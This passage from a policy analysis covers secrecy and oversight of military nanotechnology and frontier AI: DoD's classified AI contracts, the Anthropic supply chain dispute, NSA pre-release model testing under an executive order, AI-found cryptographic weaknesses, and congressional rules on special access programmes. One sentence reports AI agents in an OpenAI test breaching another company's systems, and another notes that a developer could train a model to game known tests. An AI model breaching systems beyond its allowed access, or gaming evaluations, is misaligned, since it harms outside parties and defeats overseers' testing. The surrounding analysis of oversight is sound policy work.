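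The German physicist Jürgen Altmann considered molecular manufacturing but concentrated on weapons that might come from existing research. In the 2005 report and a 2006 book, *Military Nanotechnology*, he applied preventive arms control, which means limiting a weapon before armies deploy it. He used three criteria to judge a new technology: whether it would undermine arms-control treaties or the laws of war, whether it would make military confrontations less stable or spread to more countries, and whether it would endanger people or their rights. He proposed limits in seven areas.

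| Technology | A main concern | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors smaller than a few centimetres | Less stable confrontations | Ban |
| Small arms and ammunition without metal | Weaker arms-control treaties | No development |
| Non-medical changes to soldiers' bodies | Use before society has debated it | Ten-year moratorium |
| Armed autonomous systems | Breaches of the laws of war | Ban, or at least a human decision before weapons fire |
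| Mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres | Use by terrorists | Ban with very few exceptions |
| Small satellites and launchers | Attacks on other satellites | Ban on all space weapons |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Weaker existing bans | Stronger versions of the existing treaties |

Many of these limits would be easier to check than a ban on assemblers, because an inspector can measure a robot without knowing how its materials work. But they would also affect ordinary products such as toys and civilian drones, many of which are smaller than 50 centimetres. Altmann expected that preventing misuse in the long run would require very intrusive inspections and international criminal law.

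### What the United States paid for

Reynolds describes how the US government could have kept nanotechnology mostly secret. It could have drawn researchers into classified projects, classified some discoveries from the moment they were made, as it does with nuclear data, and used export controls and contracts to hold back civilian work. It instead chose a public programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which has coordinated research spending across federal agencies since 2000. DoD belongs to it, and the Heritage Foundation's *Nanotechnology and National Security* reports that every branch of the armed forces was doing nanotechnology research.

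In fiscal 2001, the initiative's first full year, DoD accounted for about $125 million of its $464 million, or 27 per cent. Altmann put the military share at between a quarter and a third in 2005, and estimated that the United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. By the mid-2010s, DoD's share of the initiative had fallen to roughly a tenth. These figures cover only what agencies choose to report as nanotechnology, so some of the fall may come from changes in labelling, and a secret programme would not appear in them.

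Little of the public money went to the technology that had caused the alarm. Drexler complained on the website Edge that short-term projects were drawing resources away from molecular machines. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle, two advocates of molecular manufacturing, wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that no country had a national programme to design an assembler.

The best-known military project was the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies, which the US Army set up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2002 with $50 million for five years. Its researchers aimed to make lighter uniforms that could protect soldiers from bullets and toxins, monitor their health and help treat their wounds. The first industrial partners were the chemical company DuPont, the arms maker Raytheon and the hospital group Partners HealthCare. The Army has renewed the contract several times.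 The institute does unclassified basic research, and its scientists publish in ordinary journals, because MIT does not allow classified research on its campus. But the institute also works with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, an off-campus defence research centre that does classified work.

### The reviews under the 2003 act

In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised nearly $3.7 billion for civilian agencies. The Act required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the whole initiative every three years. It also required two other studies, one on the responsible development of nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines, and one on whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used to manufacture materials and devices.

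Self-assembly is an odd term for what Drexler proposed. Chemists already knew that some molecules arrange themselves, and the dispute was over machines that would put molecules in place. The council's committee looked at both. Phoenix notes in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (2005) that the committee also invited one of the technology's main advocates to give evidence.

The committee's 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, found that self-assembly could produce simple materials and devices but was unlikely to be enough for complex ones. It concluded that no one could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of Drexler's more ambitious systems, or say which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding scientists who could link the theory to experiments. The committee neither endorsed molecular manufacturing nor declared it impossible, so advocates and sceptics could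 both find support in the report.

The law required the reviews, so this check on military research did not depend on a leak or a scandal, and anyone could read the results. But the reviewers could only advise, and their task gave them no way to examine special access programmes. This was a large gap, because they were reviewing a public initiative and could easily have missed a secret one running alongside it.

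### How far the technology has come

By late 2026 no one had publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler or a nanofactory that could copy itself. In 2003 Phoenix predicted that molecular manufacturing would almost certainly arrive within three decades and perhaps within ten years (Kurzweil Library, *Molecular Manufacturing*, 2003). The ten-year forecast has failed, and the thirty-year one runs until about 2033. Kosal, in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, also found that the promised new class of weapons had not yet appeared.

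Drexler and the physicist Richard Jones favoured starting with soft, biological materials, while another physicist, Philip Moriarty, had more hope for building with hard materials and scanning microscopes. Researchers have made more progress on the biological route. They can now design proteins that do not exist in nature, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. These proteins can bind to a virus or speed up a reaction, but they are not programmable factories.

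Several of the weapons on Altmann's list were developed without any breakthrough in nanotechnology. Russia and Ukraine have used small armed drones in enormous numbers, and some can steer themselves to a target in the last part of the flight. These drones depend on cheap electronics, batteries and software, most of which companies developed in public. Altmann's warning came many years before the drones reached the battlefield, so governments' failure to act in this case was not due to a lack of information.

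### Whether a secret programme would have shown

The lack of public evidence is a reason to doubt that there has been a secret effort to build an assembler, but how strong a reason depends on how likely such an effort would have been to leave evidence. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent estimate that a secret programme exists. If the programme would be small and have a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden, finding no sign of it should lower the estimate only to about 9 per cent. If it would be large and have a 20 per cent chance of staying hidden, the estimate should fall to about 2 per cent.

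A small programme would be easy to hide. Reynolds notes that the main tools are computers and microscopes that laboratories often build themselves. Satellites would have nothing like a uranium enrichment plant to photograph, and the work could pass for ordinary electronics or biotechnology until it was well advanced.

A large programme would be harder to keep secret. Gubrud expected a serious effort to cost billions of dollars, and Timber Wind leaked after about four years on a much smaller budget. But the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed out of the newspapers until 1945, although wartime censorship helped and Soviet spies knew about it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. If the few specialists in molecular machines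 stopped publishing, that would be a better warning sign than anything in a budget.

The state of the science is a stronger reason to doubt that a finished assembler exists in secret. A hidden team would have had to solve problems that the whole open field has not solved, with fewer people to find its mistakes. This argument does not rule out a secret project that is still struggling, and it has almost no bearing on classified uses of ordinary nanomaterials in sensors or armour, some of which probably exist.

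Because the basic research was open, scientists could argue about whether assemblers would work. In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one by one. In a 2003 exchange in a chemistry trade magazine, Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers, since enzymes guide reactions without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make most of the materials Drexler had in mind. They never settled the matter, but while Timber Wind was secret, its engineers had no comparable critic outside the programme.

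Openness also made some of the government's interest visible. An intelligence organisation paid for the National Research Council's public report *Nanotechnology for the Intelligence Community* (2005), although the report does not show what the agencies did with its advice. Similarly, the soldier institute's papers show what its scientists discovered, but not whether the Army or a contractor has turned a discovery into a classified device, how well any such device works or whether anyone has tested its safety.

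## Frontier AI in classified contracts and classified testing

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have mostly been developed by companies with private money and sold to the public. Early writers on nanotechnology feared the opposite, that governments would build something dangerous in secret before the public knew it was possible. With frontier AI, state secrecy begins when a defence ministry installs a model on a classified network, or when government experts test one before its release. Anyone can test a commercial chatbot for faults, but very few people can learn what an army does with the same model or what government experts found in a model before its release.

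### The 2025 contracts

In mid-2025 the Department of Defense (DoD) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four American AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as the first frontier AI company to deploy models on classified government networks.

In May 2026 Stanley, the head of DoD's AI office, told a House subcommittee that the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the campaign against Iran, and had cut targeting work from days to seconds (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Maven began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage, much like the software in Deeks's example of the farmer's truck, and now has more than 50,000 users. Stanley gave no figure for mistaken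 targets, which an outside examiner would probably ask for first.

Secrecy may soon begin earlier, at the training stage. Stanley described plans for government computing centres of 100 megawatts or more, where DoD could train the largest models on classified data. A model trained there might never have a public version, in which case outsiders could not even try it themselves.

### Anthropic's two limits

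DoD began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal weapons that operate without human control.

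DoD rejected those terms. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. DoD's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove all Anthropic products and barred contractors from using them in DoD work. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic puts its lost business at billions of dollars.

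Replacing Claude took DoD months rather than years. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work, including everything on Maven, had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In the same post, he oversees some special access programmes (SAPs), so the official who brings in new AI may also have to check secret work that uses it.

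Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the designation made under a law that covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She found that the law did not apply to a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. Lin also concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

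The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law about the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority counted that training as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law applies to what a supplier does to its product, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. The ruling does not stop the rest of the federal government from buying Claude.

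On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The Trump administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

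A supplier can limit how its model is used in classified work by writing the limit into the contract or by training the model to refuse. If an analyst on a classified network asks a model to search bulk location data and pick out Americans to watch, a model trained to refuse may do so even if no one at the company knows about the request. A contract clause helps only if someone at the company learns of the breach, and most of its staff have neither the clearance nor the need-to-know. Training is therefore better suited to classified work, but if the September ruling stands, using it gives DoD a legal ground for excluding the supplier.

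### Eight suppliers and one phrase

On 1 May 2026 DoD announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that DoD wants the tools to combine data and help commanders understand situations and make decisions. It also wants to avoid depending on any single supplier. Michael later said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute.

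The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, DoD's ratings for its most restricted cloud systems. Level 6 systems hold information up to Secret, and Level 7 systems hold more sensitive material. Oracle says its government cloud also serves special access programs (SAPs), so commercial AI could be used in those programs.

The public knows little about the terms. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, the Democratic senator Warren (2026) complained that DoD had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the fact that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. An earlier letter in March had not produced them either. Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements and for answers, in unclassified form where possible, by 20 July. The questions included:

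- whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms, and whether DoD had offered any of them limits that it refused to give Anthropic;
- whether DoD uses AI to choose targets, and how it checks that the results are accurate;
- whether it uses or plans to use AI on bulk data about Americans, including data it buys from commercial brokers;
- what testing it does to compare one company's model with another's for a given task;
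- why it chose Reflection, which had not publicly released a model.

DoD has named the companies, the networks and its general aims. OpenAI published an account of its agreement in February, but Warren still had to ask whether the same wording applied in May. DoD's figures on how much its staff use AI are hard to interpret. On 1 May it reported that people had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. Two weeks later Stanley put the number from the platform's "Agent Factory" at just over 60,000, though the two counts may cover different things. GenAI.mil is also an unclassified tool, so its popularity is poor evidence about the classified networks.

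### Should a supplier set the limits?

DoD holds that defence software must be available for every lawful purpose. There is a good democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the management of an AI company. A company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something more popular, or change its rules after a takeover. There is also a practical danger that a commander who has built a plan around a model may find out mid-operation that it will not do what the plan requires. The majority in the September ruling thought DoD could reasonably fear this.

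The argument for supplier limits starts from gaps in the law. Warren points out that no statute prohibits lethal autonomous weapons and that DoD regularly buys commercial datasets containing personal information about Americans. A DoD directive requires weapon designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but DoD can change its own directive. A promise to stay within the law therefore leaves DoD free to do things that Congress has never voted on. The supplier may also know more than DoD about where the model fails.

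DoD's case would be stronger if someone outside the department could tell whether a classified use was lawful. A promise of lawful use on a classified network depends mainly on the department's lawyers and the few outsiders with access. That is a good reason to strengthen oversight by those outsiders, but a weaker reason to let a company decide, because the company cannot see most of what happens on the network either.

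The dispute also showed how little power a supplier has. Its terms have an effect only when the customer negotiates or when someone asks the model for something it was trained to refuse. A supplier can withhold its product, but it cannot stop the work once the customer finds a replacement, and DoD found several. Outsiders would not normally hear about such a disagreement, but the public learned about this one because both sides argued publicly and then went to court.

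A supplier's terms are not an external check, because the supplier profits from the contract. Patel doubted that technology companies would restrain the military when it was their customer. Anthropic tried to, at great expense, but eight other companies signed under the broader standard. This supports Patel's view of the industry, unless those eight companies' unpublished contracts contain limits that DoD has not mentioned.

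### Executive Order 14409

Apart from the contracts that govern its use of finished models, the government has arrangements for examining models before their release, which began in its civilian agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now does this testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company.

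On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA is a DoD agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a four-step procedure.

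1. Officials develop a classified set of tests that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities, such as how well it can find and exploit flaws in software.
2. The director of the NSA decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
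4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include the operators of power grids or hospitals, who could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals do.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave excellent advice on making toxins but was mediocre at hacking could fall outside the procedure.

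The order rules out any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Developers can therefore decline to take part, or release a model even if it does alarmingly well on the tests. The Congressional Research Service sees three possible gaps: major developers might refuse to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the dangers. It adds that storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would create an attractive target for spies.

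In practice, the government may have more influence than the order gives it. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) later reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article does not name those models or explain what legal power officials used. Companies may simply have agreed, since Anthropic's experience gives those with government contracts good reason to avoid a dispute.

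VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models properly. But the NSA is also likely to use them. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The ability to break into computers that makes a model dangerous to American hospitals also makes it useful to an agency that spies on foreign networks. Even if the NSA tests such a model honestly, it may have its own reasons to want the developer to finish it.

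### The framework that stayed private

The order gave officials 60 days to turn this outline into a working framework. On Monday, 3 August, the White House said it had met the deadline but would not describe the framework's contents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, officials reviewed the finished version with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

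The order makes the tests classified, and the threshold is also classified, but nothing in the order makes the framework secret. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. The administration gave no fuller public explanation.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. It reportedly covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*) that officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and even the developer's employees would have limited access. The framework appears to exclude models with open weights,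 which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American procedure could do little about them.

Officials also reportedly told companies to submit models that were as close as possible to launch. Testing then makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get, but it misses the period when only the company's own staff are using the model. Nolan notes that many earlier proposals have overlooked this period. It can be dangerous. In 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

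Critics with different views on AI regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated in secret. Lori Trahan, a member of the House of Representatives who wants a civilian agency to take over the task, said people should be able to see and question the process. Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval, which they had no clear way to get for their own.

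A Semafor columnist was less worried, arguing that AI testing is at such an early stage that the government has little to hide yet. The columnist concedes that nobody would accept secret safety tests for medicines or cars, but sees the reviews' real value as giving the state early warning of new capabilities, including ones it might want for its own cyber operations and would keep private anyway. That is plausible, but it also means people should not treat a completed review as evidence that a model is safe.

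There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, but a weak one for keeping the procedure secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the NSA considers most serious. Publishing who conducts the reviews, how long they last or what happens when a model exceeds the threshold creates neither danger. The Defense Science Board made much the same distinction about Timber Wind.

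The framework's effectiveness as a check on frontier AI depends on the developer at almost every stage. The developer decides whether to begin the process and when the model is ready for testing. Officials can then test the model and ask about its design and training data, but they have no formal power to stop its release. The results go to the government and, where officials think it appropriate, to developers and researchers. The order does not require anyone to report them to Congress or the public.

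### The weaknesses in encryption

Within months, the NSA faced a harder problem than whether to delay a product, because AI models had become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in cryptography, which keeps bank transfers, medical records and military messages private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published openly in July, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and improved attacks on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

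The companies took later, more serious findings to the government instead of publishing them. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

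On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies issued the first official warning, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Eight large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publicly supported the advice.

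The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency had made the request several weeks earlier and had also asked the companies to confine any later work to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal's (2026) summary of the article. VandeHei adds that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

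The NSA probably asked because it had no obvious way to give an order. Officials cannot normally classify purely private research, and the companies had made these discoveries while testing their own models. Mathematics is not "born secret" as nuclear weapons data are. The government could have imposed a patent secrecy order only if someone had applied for a patent.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI answered in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made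 the discoveries.

The statement does not mention the request for a pause or promise to stop. The companies defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing the research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. The news agency AFP took this to mean that the tests were continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied.

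OpenAI, at least, seems to have narrowed the work. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop putting cryptography problems to the company's models and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* adds that research on breaking encryption continued there on a need-to-know basis. OpenAI, a private company, thus applied one of the state's main secrecy rules to its own discoveries, apparently without anyone classifying them. The reports are consistent if the companies moved the research to smaller groups, but nobody involved has confirmed that.

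There is a strong case for keeping the methods secret, since even a small group could immediately use a working attack on common encryption. The case for pausing the research is weaker. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third could probably do the same, and a request from the NSA would not bind a laboratory in China. A pause might still have gained some time. It would also have left less dangerous material for spies to steal from companies that, as VandeHei notes, are responsible for their own security.

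Secrecy about the methods also makes it hard for anyone else to judge how serious the weaknesses are. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. His statement is useful confirmation from outside the United States, but the centre is part of a British intelligence agency. Academic cryptographers normally settle such questions by trying to reproduce an attack, but here they have no details to examine.

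The order did not require the companies to come forward, and the system worked as well as it did because they chose to. The NSA could learn what they told it and could ask them to stop. The people who depended on the encryption heard last, and the delay may have harmed them. In its December warning, the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read once they had the means, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. That collection grows every month the old methods stay in use. The warning gave no technical details but still led some organisations to move faster, and it might have done the same in the summer. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's internet traffic, moved the planned completion of its own upgrade from 2029 to 2027 because of what its chief executive called new information.

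## Notifying Congress of secret programmes

The Department of Defense (DoD) must tell Congress about its special access programs (SAPs) without being asked, whereas Senator Warren had to request the AI contracts by letter. Congress imposed this duty in December 1987, the year Timber Wind began. The duty is now set out in section 119 of title 10 of the US Code, the title on the armed forces.

### What section 119 requires

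By 1 March each year, the Secretary of Defense must report to Congress how much DoD is requesting for special access programmes (SAPs) in the next budget. For each programme, the report must briefly describe the work and its main milestones. It must also give the cost in each past year, the estimated total cost, and the expected cost for the current year, the budget year and the four years after that.

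The report goes to what Title 10 of the U.S. Code calls the defence committees. These are the House and Senate Armed Services committees, which authorise programmes, and the two Appropriations committees and their defence subcommittees, which fund them.

A second report, due by 1 February, covers new SAPs. DoD must justify each one, estimate its total cost and identify existing programmes with a similar technology or mission, which might help legislators spot duplicate spending. DoD must also give 14 days' notice before it changes a SAP's classification or makes classified information about it public, unless exceptional circumstances prevent this. If it changes its criteria for creating SAPs, it must promptly tell the committees why.

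The Secretary can leave information out of these reports after deciding, case by case, that including it would harm national security. This waiver makes the programme a waived SAP. The committee leaders must then receive the missing information and the Secretary's reason for withholding it. Because these leaders come from both parties, a president's allies in Congress cannot easily keep a programme to themselves.

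Only the last rule can delay the work. A SAP may not begin until DoD has notified the defence committees and 30 days have passed. Congress added this wait in 1990, and it took effect in October 1991, too late to apply to Timber Wind. During the 30 days, the committees can ask questions, object in private or threaten the programme's funding, but they have no veto, and the programme can go ahead if they do nothing.

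Section 119 does not require DoD to report hazards, accidents or ethical objections. An accurate report on Larch Aerosols could describe a test of army masks and give its exact cost without mentioning the weak filters in the test chamber.

### The Larch project, with and without a waiver

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 officials ask for SAP protection for Larch's tests. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, the central SAP office opens a project in a standing "umbrella", the department's name for a top-level SAP that contains smaller ones. This umbrella holds new projects only until they have a permanent place. The officials have 45 days, until 15 April, to propose one. Without a decision or an extension, the project ends after 210 days, on 27 September. The instruction does not require the department to tell Congress when it opens the project.

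In this example, the Deputy Secretary wants a new umbrella programme for the tests, and written notice reaches the committees on 1 June. The table follows section 119 as Congress wrote it, before a later law affected the two annual reports.

| Date | What happens | Ordinary SAP: who learns | Waived SAP: who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Project opens | No one in Congress | No one in Congress |
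| 1 June 2027 | Notice of the new SAP | Defence committees | Probably only their leaders and a few staff |
| 1 July 2027 | Earliest start | No new notice | No new notice |
| 1 February 2028 | Justification, total cost and similar programmes | Defence committees | Leaders receive whatever the report omits |
| 1 March 2028 | Description, milestones and yearly costs | Defence committees | Leaders receive whatever the report omits |

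The four full committees have roughly 175 members, about a third of Congress. DoD's instruction entitles all of them to access ordinary SAPs within their committee's field. For a waived SAP, it allows access only to each committee's chair, ranking member, staff directors and one security manager. Each committee has two staff directors, one for each party, so the total is 20 people, including eight legislators. Section 119 also counts the two defence subcommittees as committees. If DoD does the same, the total rises to 30 people, including 12 legislators, or fewer if someone holds two posts. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary can approve others.

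The table's entry is "probably" because the waiver does not mention the 30-day rule. As the law is worded, DoD must still notify the defence committees of a waived SAP and wait 30 days. The public rules do not explain how DoD can notify a committee of a programme that most of its members are not allowed to know about. DoD most likely notifies the committee's leaders privately.

The result may be different if officials put Larch's tests under an existing umbrella. The instruction expressly applies the 30-day wait to new umbrellas, which DoD expects to be rare. For smaller changes, it requires the central office to notify the committees but sets no waiting period, so a committee could learn of the Larch tests only after they had begun. The lack of a waiting period is hard to reconcile with section 119, which makes no exception for small SAPs, because DoD counts every programme under an umbrella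 as a SAP.

### Did the annual reports lapse?

The legal duty to send the two annual reports appears to have ended on 31 December 2021. To cut old paperwork, Congress decided in 2015 that the reports its annual defence acts required as of April 2015 would end two years later. A 2016 law extended many of them, including both annual SAP reports, until the end of 2021. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* show that Congress later kept several other reports, including one on National Guard equipment. No amendment up to December 2024 kept the SAP reports.

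This is easy to miss because Congress never deleted the two requirements from section 119. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* still contained both in August 2026, and the notes that ended them are attached to a different section.

The 30-day notice was not on the list, so it seems to have survived. The committees may still get much the same figures, since DoD promised in its 2024 instruction to give them any further budget material they request within their jurisdiction, but they now have to know what to ask for. The lapse also weakens the rule on waived SAPs, because the duty to inform committee leaders applies to information that the Secretary leaves out of a required report. If no annual report is due, that duty covers little. DoD still treats waived SAPs as subject to congressional oversight, but a committee of its own senior officials conducts the annual review of their status.

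### Secret programmes under other labels

DoD can also protect a programme with alternative compensatory control measures, a lighter form of extra secrecy in which officials restrict classified information to a list of people without creating a SAP. If Congress regulated only SAPs, the department could avoid the reports by using these measures instead. Congress closed this gap in December 2016 with section 119a.

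The rules in the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* closely follow those for SAPs in section 119, with the same annual reports, waiver and 30-day wait. Unlike section 119, they let the Secretary start a programme immediately if waiting would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The Secretary must then notify the committees within ten days and justify the decision.

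The 2021 cut-off did not affect these reports, because Congress first required them after April 2015. The law therefore still requires an annual report on the lighter form of secrecy but apparently not on the stricter one, and nothing suggests that Congress intended this.

On 27 December 2021, four days before the SAP reports lapsed, a new law barred the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defence committees' access to classified programmes. The ban covers SAPs, but the law does not specify how it applies alongside the waiver, which limits access by design.

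Most civilian agencies with special access programmes follow a separate law with a weaker waiver. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, an agency head can leave sensitive details out of a report but must still give those details to the full oversight committees and the leaders of Congress. It may be right to share military secrets with fewer people than those of a civilian department, but Congress could write a similar rule for the Department of Defense.

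### Access for members, staff and auditors

A legislator entitled to read about a SAP may still have difficulty doing so. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a 2012 Air Force instruction under which members of Congress receive their clearances automatically on election. But ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Removes Screening Questionnaire on Special Access Program* (2021) reports that, until September 2021, DoD asked the members and committee staff who oversee it five screening questions before giving them access to a SAP, and any "yes" led to further inquiries.

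Members outside the defence and intelligence committees need approval from DoD's central SAP office, which first consults the defence committees' leaders. If one of those leaders objects, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides. The same Air Force instruction treated a member's request on their own behalf like a request from anyone else.

Staff do most of the reading in Congress, and few of them can see SAPs. Each defence committee may have one professional staff member from each party with access to all the ordinary SAPs in its field. The Department of Defense (DoD) bars members' personal staff completely, so a senator cannot ask a trusted science adviser to check Larch's figures. Larch cannot report the problem to Congress on its own initiative either, because DoD's 2024 directive forbids contractors to give Congress SAP material without the central office's approval. That office also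 keeps a record of what Congress receives.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, can also help because its staff have the time and training to examine a programme's accounts and management. Under the 2024 instruction, DoD officials may admit eligible GAO staff to a SAP for a specific project. The director of the central office must first consult the defence committees' leaders, unless a law has already given GAO the task. GAO can recommend changes to a programme but cannot stop it.

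These conditions leave DoD with some control over its auditors, but it has cooperated with GAO more than the CIA has. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs* reports that GAO has long examined highly sensitive DoD programmes and published many reports on SAPs, some of them unclassified. It quotes a 1994 CIA memorandum that contrasted the CIA's "hard line" with the defence intelligence agencies' general willingness to cooperate. In 2010 the Obama administration threatened to veto a bill that would have let GAO audit intelligence programmes at Congress's request. That same year, DoD issued a directive that gave GAO access to SAPs, including intelligence ones, if the central office agreed.

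### Patrols, alarms and incentives

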